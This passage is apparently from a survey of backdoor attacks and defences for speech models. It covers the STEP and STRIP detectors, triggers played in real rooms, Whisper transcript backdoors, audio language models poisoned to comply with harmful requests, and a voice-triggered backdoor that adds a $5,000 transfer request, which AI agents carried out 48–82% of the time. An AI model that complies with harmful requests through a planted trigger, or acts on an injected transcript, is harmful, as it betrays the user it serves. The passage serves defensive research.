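
It uses three values of α, with five random recordings for each, and records the share of mixtures that change the model's answer at each value. These three shares form the first stability profile. Clean speech might give 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 as the other recording gets louder, while a recording with a strong trigger might give 0, 0 and 0.2.

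STEP applies 11 fixed changes that preserve the recording's meaning, such as added noise, room echo, low-pass filtering, resampling and a different speed. A person would still hear the same words, and a good model should usually give the same answer. If a change damages the trigger, the answer may change from the attacker's label to the correct one. STEP records a 1 for each change that alters the answer and a 0 for each that doesn't, which gives a second profile of 11 numbers.

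Each profile has its own detector, a one-class support vector machine that learns a boundary around the profiles of clean recordings and gives higher scores to profiles that don't fit. The defender can train it without triggered recordings or a guess about the trigger, but needs new clean profiles for each model because models respond differently to noise and mixing.

STEP puts both scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and combines them. If *b* is the score from the mixing test and *p* the score from the meaning-preserving test, the combined score is

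s = (1 − β)p + βb

The weight β depends on how much each score varies among clean recordings:

β = (1 / variance of b) / (1 / variance of p + 1 / variance of b)

The score with the lower variance gets more weight. If the variance is 0.01 for *b* and 0.04 for *p*, β is 100 / (25 + 100), or 0.8. STEP flags a recording when its combined score exceeds a threshold that the defender sets from clean recordings.

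### Seven attacks

Wang and colleagues report AUROC and the equal error rate. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random triggered recording gets a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. The equal error rate is the false-alarm rate at the threshold where it equals the miss rate, so lower is better.

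In the main experiment, an x-vector network had to identify 251 speakers, and the attacker had altered 20% of its training data. The table compares STEP with a version of STRIP that made ten mixtures per recording.

| Trigger | STRIP: AUROC | STEP: AUROC | STRIP: equal error rate | STEP: equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tone | 99.97% | 99.97% | 0.77% | 0.51% |
| "Ultrasonic" tone | 99.97% | 100.00% | 0.52% | 0.06% |
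| Environmental sound | 100.00% | 99.85% | 0.12% | 0.31% |
| Pitch and short signal (PBSM) | 91.61% | 97.34% | 14.51% | 8.47% |
| Guitar-style effects (JingleBack) | 88.42% | 94.96% | 18.97% | 8.13% |
| Changed emotion | 76.56% | 97.65% | 29.67% | 6.78% |
| Room echo (TrojanRoom) | 76.23% | 95.67% | 30.19% | 7.53% |
| Average | 90.39% | 97.92% | 13.54% | 4.54% |

STEP's equal error rate averages 4.54%, but it is much lower for the three added sounds (0.3%) than for the four triggers that change the speech (7.7%). STRIP does about as well as STEP on the added sounds. JingleBack has the lowest AUROC and PBSM the highest equal error rate.

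STEP needs both tests because each is weaker on different triggers. The mixing test alone was little better than guessing for changed emotion and room echo, with AUROCs of 56.61% and 58.13%. The meaning-preserving test alone reached about 94% for both, but only 89.52% for the fixed tone. On changed emotion and room echo, combining the scores gave a slightly higher equal error rate than the meaning-preserving test alone.

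Three other detectors from image research did much worse. SCALE-UP changes the volume of each recording, but most speech software evens out the volume first, so it did no better than chance. In a speaker verification system without that step, its AUROC was above 98%. TeCo, which tests how predictions respond to several kinds of damage, had an AUROC of 4.77% for the room echo trigger. Reversing its scores would have raised this to 95.23%, but a defender wouldn't know to do that, and it would have ruined TeCo's performance on the ultrasonic tone.

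STEP also worked on the 12-class version of Speech Commands. With an x-vector network, its AUROC was 97.5% and its equal error rate was 4.4%. The equal error rates were higher on a CNN (10.6%) and a recurrent network (11.7%), which are more like the networks in small devices.

For a physical test, the team played triggered recordings through a loudspeaker in a meeting room and recorded them on three phones. They played ten recordings for each of three triggers (the fixed tone, environmental sound and room echo) on each of two tasks, which gave 180 phone recordings. STEP flagged every recording in which the attack still worked. But the team reports no false-alarm rate for clean speech played through the same loudspeaker, so readers can't tell whether STEP detected the triggers or the effects of playing and re-recording the sound.

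The high poisoning rate may also make STEP look better than it would be in practice. Gao and colleagues found that STRIP generally caught stronger attacks more easily, and an attacker who alters 1% of the data may plant a weaker backdoor than one who alters 20%. Wang and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about STEP, leaving that for future work. They argue that a trigger robust enough to survive the meaning-preserving changes would tend to dominate the mixtures and so be caught by the mixing test.

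### False alarms when attacks are rare

A detector with a 4.54% false-alarm rate flags about 454 of 10,000 clean commands, however rare attacks are. Someone who gives ten commands a day would get a false alarm about every two days. The table shows the detector's results when different numbers of triggered commands are added to those 10,000 clean ones, assuming it also misses 4.54% of the triggered commands.

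| Triggered commands | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 | 454 | 0.2% |
| 10 | About 10 | 454 | 2% |
| 100 | 95 | 454 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 955 | 454 | 68% |

AUROC and the equal error rate don't reveal this problem, because neither depends on how common attacks are. With the CNN for spoken commands, there would be 1,060 false alarms.

A defender can choose a stricter threshold. Based on STRIP's result for the waveform network, a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would give 50 false alarms in 10,000 recordings and miss about 8% of attacks. If ten of those recordings were attacks, about one alarm in six would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%. Estimating such a low rate takes many clean recordings, because with only 1,000, the threshold would depend on the single most unusual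 one.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the device does next. If it asks the person to repeat the command and blocks it only when the repeat also sets off the detector, it would block about 21 of the 10,000 clean commands, assuming the two alarms are independent. They may not be, since someone with an unusual voice might set off the detector repeatedly.

Counting the labels of flagged recordings could also expose the attacker's target, but only if attacks are fairly common. With ten equally common words, each would get about 45 false alarms. Ten attacks would raise the count for "stop" to about 55, which could easily happen by chance, while 100 attacks would raise it to about 140.

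### Would a phoneme look suspicious?

A trigger that is a phoneme already in the spoken words might not show the instability that STEP looks for. A model needs phonemes to recognise words, so it has to recognise them despite noise, echo and changes of speed. If the trigger is the middle consonant of "visual", a change that leaves the word clear probably leaves the trigger clear too. Mixing in another recording would cover the consonant along with the rest of the word, so the model's answer might change as often as it does for clean speech.

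The closest evidence comes from the natural-voice backdoor, whose trigger is also part of the speech. On Whisper-medium, its average success rate fell only from 90.2% to 81.4% with added noise and to 83.5% with moderate echo. STEP uses both kinds of change, and neither would have altered the model's answer in most cases. Krčo and colleagues didn't test the backdoor against STRIP or STEP.

Natural triggers also undermine a detector trained only on clean recordings. A defender can easily collect recordings without a strange tone, but common phonemes occur throughout ordinary speech. If the n sound were the trigger, the supposedly clean examples would include clips of "nine", "seven" and "one", and the detector would learn to treat their profiles as normal.

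Replacing a phoneme might be easier to detect because the difference between "stop" and "stob" is brief and quiet. Noise or filtering could hide it and change the model's answer back to "stop". An added syllable is more like a fixed tone, which both detectors catch well, but the speech that the defender mixes in could mask a quiet syllable.

These are predictions, because the experiments with *SpeechGuard*, STEP and STRIP on speech included no phoneme triggers. A fair test would measure the miss rate separately for phonemes that occur naturally, phonemes that replace others and added syllables. It would also measure the false-alarm rate on clean words that contain similar sounds.

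## Do the attacks work in real rooms and on larger speech models?

Many triggers still work when played through a loudspeaker, though usually less reliably than when software mixes them into a file. None of the room tests used a phoneme as the trigger. Backdoors also work on larger models that transcribe sentences or answer spoken questions, but changing a whole sentence is harder than changing one label, and further training on clean speech removes some of these backdoors.

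### Playing a trigger through the air

When software adds a trigger *t* to a recording *x*, the model receives exactly x + t. In a room, the microphone picks up something closer to

y = h₁ ∗ x + h₂ ∗ g ∗ t + n

Here *n* is background noise and *g* is the effect of the loudspeaker. h₁ describes how the room changes sound travelling from the person to the microphone, and h₂ describes the same for sound from the loudspeaker. ∗ stands for convolution, which adds up delayed and weakened copies of a sound. If a sound travels 1 metre directly to the microphone and 4.4 metres after reflecting off a wall, the reflected copy arrives about 10 milliseconds after the direct one.

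Echo can smear a short trigger into the sounds that follow it. Small loudspeakers reproduce deep bass and very high frequencies poorly. In open air, a sound loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, which brings it closer to the level of the background noise. In the early Android test, a 21 kHz tone generally failed when someone was speaking, because the voice was louder.

Timing is another problem, because an attacker doesn't know when a person will start to speak. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Audio-domain position-independent backdoor attack via unnoticeable triggers* by placing the trigger at random points in the training recordings. They adjusted the trigger and the model together, simulated the distortion that playback causes, and shaped the trigger to resemble an everyday sound. The attack success rate averaged more than 99% in both digital and physical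 tests, on spoken commands and on speaker recognition.

*FlowMur* points out that this attack requires control of the victim's model and the ability to change the whole training set. The trigger is also audible, and when Cai and colleagues tested the attack as PIBA, their listeners found the clips unnatural.

*FlowMur* needs only a substitute network and recordings of the target word. In the room tests, an iPhone 13 played recordings that already contained the trigger, and a MacBook recorded them. The table gives the results at one metre.

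| Place | Background noise | Speech Commands: clean accuracy | Speech Commands: attack success rate | Persian words: clean accuracy | Persian words: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 38 dB | 94.81% | 82.67% | 88.04% | 80.48% |
| Restaurant | 50 dB | 72.69% | 63.56% | 69.86% | 60.69% |

When the audio was not played over the air, the attack success rates were 99.83% and 98.29%. Ordinary recognition was also much less accurate in the restaurant, but this explains little of the attack's success there. If the mistakes on Speech Commands were spread evenly over the nine wrong words, only about 3% of clips would be labeled as the target word by chance.

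The attack success rate fell as distance increased from 0.5 to 4 metres, especially in the restaurant. Replacing the MacBook with a Dell laptop lowered it by 1 to 5 percentage points. In one test at one metre, including background noise when creating the trigger and poisoning the data raised the attack success rate by about 8 points and clean accuracy by about 7.

Six people also took part in a live test in the laboratory. Each sat in front of the MacBook, with the iPhone a metre away, and said every command ten times with the trigger playing and ten times without it. The attack success rate was above 79% for all six, and clean accuracy was above 90%.

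In this test, the trigger and the speech both played at about 55 decibels, the level of normal conversation. In the digital experiments, the trigger was 30 decibels quieter than the speech, which in the laboratory would have put it well below the background noise. In a separate listening test, 68% of participants judged *FlowMur* clips to be clean, compared with 78.4% for unaltered clips. Because the listening test used quiet triggers, the two results do not show that one trigger can both go unnoticed and work on live speech.

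### Inaudible triggers and echoing rooms

*Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram* (Zhang, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a trigger that is quieter than the background noise at every frequency and has less than half the noise's total power. Unlike an ultrasonic tone, it uses only frequencies that ordinary phones and laptops can play. A model may still be able to detect such a pattern if it stays the same for long enough, because random noise partly averages out.

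The target models recognise speakers or detect wake words, such as "Hey Siri". The attack success rate was above 98.2% in digital tests and above 81.0% in physical tests. A noisier room would make the trigger harder for people to notice, but probably also harder for the model to detect.

Another attack, TrojanRoom, needs no loudspeaker because its trigger is the way a particular room echoes. *Devil in the Room* (2024) describes how the attacker simulates that echo and adds it to some of the training recordings. Speech in the room then carries the trigger. In tests at more than 5 metres, the attack success rate was over 92% for spoken commands and over 97% for speaker recognition, and clean accuracy fell by less than 3%.

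A phoneme trigger would not need a loudspeaker, because a person can say it. But echo from a loud vowel could cover a quiet consonant after it, especially when the microphone is across the room, where it picks up more echo relative to the voice. Testing this would require several people to speak the phoneme at different distances, because a single recording would leave out the variation between speakers.

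### Why a sentence is harder to change than a label

A keyword-spotting model makes one decision about a whole clip, so a brief trigger only has to change that decision. Many transcription models instead produce text one piece at a time. If the words are w₁, w₂ and so on, the probability of the whole text is

P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × P(w₃ | x, w₁, w₂) × …

To replace one sentence with another, the attack has to get every word right. If it got each word right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a five-word sentence would come out right 77% of the time and a 20-word sentence 36% of the time. In practice, each word depends on the earlier ones, because these models also use the words they have already produced. After "this is a malicious", the word "sentence" is easy to predict, so the first few words are probably the hardest for the attacker.

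A short trigger also affects only part of the recording, leaving the rest of the person's words intact. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) used a typewriter click lasting about a fifth of a second to attack a model that can transcribe speech and estimate the speaker's emotion, gender and age. A single click was enough for the attack to work on the last three tasks but not on transcription.

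When the click repeated about once a second throughout the recording, the model replaced the transcript with the attacker's sentence 99.2% of the time, at a poisoning rate of 5%. But repetition lowered the attack success rate for emotion by about 10%, perhaps because the model treated the repeated clicks as noise.

One rare phoneme in a long sentence is more like the single click than the repeated one. If these results carry over to phonemes, it might change a nearby word or the label of a short command, but not replace the whole transcript. A speaker's voice or accent has an advantage as a trigger because it lasts throughout the sentence.

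### Adding a phrase to Whisper's output

An attack is easier if it adds words to the transcript instead of replacing it. *Hidden in Plain Sound* did this with Whisper Tiny, the smallest Whisper model, which has 39 million parameters.

The experiment used a robot vehicle that takes spoken instructions in a laboratory. Seven people recorded the same 100 instructions. The attacker added a sound to the start or end of some recordings and a phrase such as "turn left" or "reboot" to their transcripts. The sounds were a finger snap, a car horn, a hydraulic lift and two versions of a forklift's reversing alarm.

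The researchers tried every combination of five sounds, five phrases and four poisoning rates, and trained a model five times for each combination. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack success rate was close to 90% for every sound placed before or after speech. The longest phrase, "move forward and stop", did not do clearly worse than the one-word "reboot".

The hydraulic lift sound did much worse on its own, succeeding barely 60% of the time. The training data also contained industrial noise with no transcript, so the model may have learned to ignore such sounds when they occur alone.

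Poisoning changed the word error rate by less than half a percentage point. But this was an easier task than general transcription, since everyone read from the same short list and the model got only about 1% of words wrong. All the tests were digital, so they do not show how well the sounds would work in a real factory.

### Removing sounds that are not speech

*Hidden in Plain Sound* tested voice-activity detection as a defence. A program called Silero VAD cuts the sound into pieces of 32 or 64 milliseconds and scores how likely each one is to be speech. The defence deletes the low-scoring pieces and joins the rest for Whisper to transcribe. Lowering the volume before scoring helped, because it reduced the scores of other sounds more than those of speech.

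The defence almost eliminated attacks that used the finger snap or the hydraulic lift. It was least effective when the car horn came right after speech, reducing the attack success rate only from about 90% to about 60%. Each score depends partly on the pieces before it, so a sound right after a sentence can be mistaken for more speech.

Stricter filtering also deletes some real speech. In the worst case, the word error rate rose from 1% to 9.5%. The researchers' recommended setting stopped most of the attacks but raised the word error rate to 4%.

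This defence is poorly suited to phoneme triggers because it is designed to keep speech. It would leave "stob" in place of "stop", and would probably keep an added syllable too. It could even leave in a car horn that sounded while someone was talking, since deleting that moment would also delete a word.

### Models that answer spoken requests

In Lin's experiments, the attacker tried to make three audio language models (Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o) comply with harmful requests that they would normally refuse. The requests covered nine kinds of harm, including fraud and malware.

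The attacker altered 5% of the training requests and paired them with harmful answers. The table shows averages over the three models.

| Trigger | Complied when the trigger was present | Refused when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Changed speed | 100% | 100% |
| Emotion | 100% | 99.3% |
| Background noise | 88.7% | 99.3% |
| Accent | 51.1% | 98.9% |
| Volume | 4.9% | 89.6% |

Accent is the closest of these triggers to a phoneme, because it changes how a person pronounces phonemes. Attacks using accent had success rates of 34% on Qwen2-Audio, 41% on Qwen2.5-Omni and 78% on MiniCPM-o. Accent also changes rhythm and intonation, so these results do not show whether the models learned the pronunciation, the rhythm or the intonation.

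The accent trigger had little effect on other collections of harmful requests. On AdvBench, a widely used collection, the models complied with 53.0% of the requests with the accent and refused only 54.7% of those without it. If they complied with the other 45.3%, the accent raised compliance by only about 8 percentage points. Most of the damage was that the models refused less often even without the accent, which ordinary safety testing could detect.

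Lin also tested Silero VAD, which cut the success rate of the background noise trigger from 88.7% to 1.3%. The speed and emotion triggers still worked 83.3% and 76.3% of the time. A second defence combined the internal numbers of the backdoored model with those of a clean one. This almost eliminated the emotion backdoor, but Qwen2.5-Omni then often gave irrelevant answers and refused at most 22% of the harmful requests that had no trigger.

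### Where the backdoor is stored

Many audio language models combine separately trained parts. An encoder turns sound into lists of numbers, a connector converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. A company may download one part and train the others itself, so the risk depends partly on which part contains the backdoor.

Fortier and colleagues trained some parts of a speech system on poisoned data and kept others clean. The system included an encoder called WavLM and a small language model, TinyLlama. When they kept one part clean, the attack still succeeded at least 84% of the time. The table shows the results of exposing only one part to the poisoned data.

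| How the model was trained | Transcription attack | Emotion attack |
|---|---|---|
| All parts on poisoned data | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| Only the encoder on poisoned data | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Only the connector on poisoned data | 59.0% | 85.3% |
| Only the language model on poisoned data | 0% | 57.1% |
| Poisoned encoder reused, other parts trained on clean data | 0% | 63.5% |
| Poisoned connector reused, other parts trained on clean data | 0% | 19.1% |
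| Poisoned language model reused, other parts trained on clean data | 0% | 17.2% |

The encoder matters most, which makes sense because it is the only part that receives the sound directly. Even so, a company that downloads a poisoned encoder and trains the rest on clean data would remove the transcription backdoor. The emotion backdoor was harder to remove. Fortier and colleagues suggest that training on correct labels does less to undo it because a frightened voice could also pass for an angry one, whereas the false transcript plainly contradicts the speech.

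They also tried activation clustering on the encoder's features. Sorting the recordings into two groups failed to find the poisoned ones in any of the four tasks, and mostly separated women's voices from men's. Sorting them into four groups worked, but they chose four by trial and error, which an auditor who doesn't know about the attack could not do.

### Backdoors in general speech models

Yun and colleagues attacked encoders called acoustic foundation models, which are general speech models. Their attack trains the model to produce almost the same internal numbers for every recording that contains the trigger, rather than to force a chosen answer. Later layers then have little information to tell "go" from "stop" or one speaker from another. With a siren as the trigger, keyword-spotting accuracy fell from 94.3% to 28.0%, and speaker identification accuracy fell from 76.9% to 0.7%. The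 siren did little harm to systems built on a clean model, where keyword-spotting accuracy, for example, was still 93.3%.

For a room test, the team played 204 recordings through an iPad and recorded them on a MacBook a metre away. They then added the siren from a second loudspeaker on the opposite side. The table shows the word error rates.

| Model | Speech alone | Speech with the siren |
|---|---|---|
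| Clean | 15.30% | 24.84% |
| Backdoored | 16.56% | 82.74% |

The siren and the speech were about equally loud, so the siren covered some of the words. This explains the rise of almost 10 percentage points in the clean model, but only a small part of the rise in the backdoored one.

A second experiment is more relevant to phonemes because it used two sounds in a fixed order. When a beep came before a dog's bark, the word error rate was 81.9%. It was below 15% when the order was reversed or only one of the sounds was present. A sequence of phonemes might work the same way, but a beep and a bark are much easier to tell apart than two consonants in running speech.

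### When the trigger is one person's voice

The natural-voice backdoor of Krčo and colleagues needs no added sound and leaves no clue in the transcript, but the attacker must control fine-tuning, for example as a dishonest model provider or employee. Training for transcription tends to make a model less sensitive to who is speaking, so the attacker first trains it to tell speakers apart. The attacker then trains it on the target speaker's recordings with false transcripts and on other people's recordings with normal ones.

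The main target was the actor Judi Dench. The attacker used two minutes of her real speech and 18 minutes of speech from a voice-cloning program. The tests used only real recordings, from sessions not used in training. In the first attack, the model had to output "I am hacked" whenever Dench spoke. The table shows averages over three training runs. "Other celebrities" are people from the same collection of recordings as Dench, and FLEURS is a separate collection of speech.

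| Model | Attack success rate | False activations: other celebrities | False activations: FLEURS | Word error rate on FLEURS, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% | 0% | 6.7%, 13.2% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 0% | 0% | 9.2%, 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 5.9%, 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% | 19.5% | 9.9%, 26.3% |

Whisper and Parakeet only transcribe speech, while the Qwen models are audio language models. A Qwen model that often printed "I am hacked" for the wrong people would soon be detected. The backdoored Whisper is harder to catch, but its word error rate on FLEURS roughly doubled. Since the original Whisper is public, a customer could notice this by running both versions on the same recordings.

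The cloned speech helped. On Whisper-medium, two minutes of real speech alone gave a success rate of 72.6%. With the cloned speech included, increasing the real speech from two minutes to four or six made almost no difference.

Dench was also an unusually easy target. For four other actors, the average success rate on Whisper-medium was between 49.9% and 67.7%. Their results also varied between training runs, with standard deviations of about 7 to 25 percentage points.

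Similar voices caused more false activations. The team tested Whisper-medium's backdoor for the actor Naomi Watts on the 16 speakers whose voices were closest to hers, and 10.9% of their recordings activated it. The larger Whisper model responded to Dench 99.5% of the time, but also to 7.2% of recordings from the voices closest to hers. When that model was tested on people with Dench's accent, all 22 false activations came from two people. So even when the average rate is low, a backdoor can activate repeatedly for a few users.

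### False meanings and bank transfers

The transcript "I am hacked" is easy to notice, so Krčo and colleagues also trained Whisper-medium to reverse the meaning of what Dench said by adding or removing a word such as "not". This worked on 35.0% of the recordings where such a change was possible, compared with 3.4% for the unaltered model. The task is harder than producing a fixed phrase because the right output depends on each sentence. The training also damaged ordinary transcription more, raising the word error rate on FLEURS from 6.7% to 19.7%.

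In the most serious test, the model transcribed Dench's words and then added a request to transfer $5,000. The team gave the transcripts to AI agents that could use a simulated bank. Whisper-medium added the request to 93.2% of Dench's recordings and 1.7% of other people's. When the request was there, the agents made the transfer at these rates:

| Agent | Transfers made |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% |
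| GPT-4o | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus | 82.3% |

About 45% to 77% of Dench's recordings would pass both steps and lead to a transfer, depending on the agent. The paper's abstract gives higher figures, 96.9% for adding the request and up to 87.5% for carrying it out, which do not match the averages in its results. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer agents may behave differently.

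Agents that look for hidden instructions in web pages or emails may miss this attack because, as *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* (Zorz, 2026) explains, the request seemed to come directly from the user. Reading the transfer back and asking the user to confirm it would give them a chance to stop it, but the confirmation would have to bypass the backdoored model, which could also change the user's "no".

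Fine-tuning on clean speech, the clearest defence, worked well on Whisper-medium but less predictably on the smaller Qwen model. Fine-tuning the Qwen model on other celebrities' speech left an attack success rate of 2.8% for the actor Dev Patel but 30.2% for Watts. With only two targets, the cause of this difference is unclear.

On Whisper-medium, as on Qwen, an attacker could overcome voice disguise by including disguised speech in training. Attack success rates then averaged about 87% with one disguise program and 59% with the other. People who use someone else's speech model without training it further are therefore most at risk.

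### Attacks on deployed systems

None of the studies described here documents a backdoor attack on a deployed speech system. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves and tested them on their own copies of models. The room tests used real phones, laptops and voices, but no outside customer relied on the answers, and the bank in the transfer experiment was simulated.

Such an attack may still have happened unnoticed, because a single wrong command looks like an ordinary recognition error and the user may have no recording to examine. To confirm an attack, an investigator would need both the recording and the model, and would have to show that the suspected trigger changes that model's answers but not those of a clean copy. The investigator would also need evidence that someone had altered the training data or the model, to distinguish a deliberate backdoor from an accidental pattern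 in the data.
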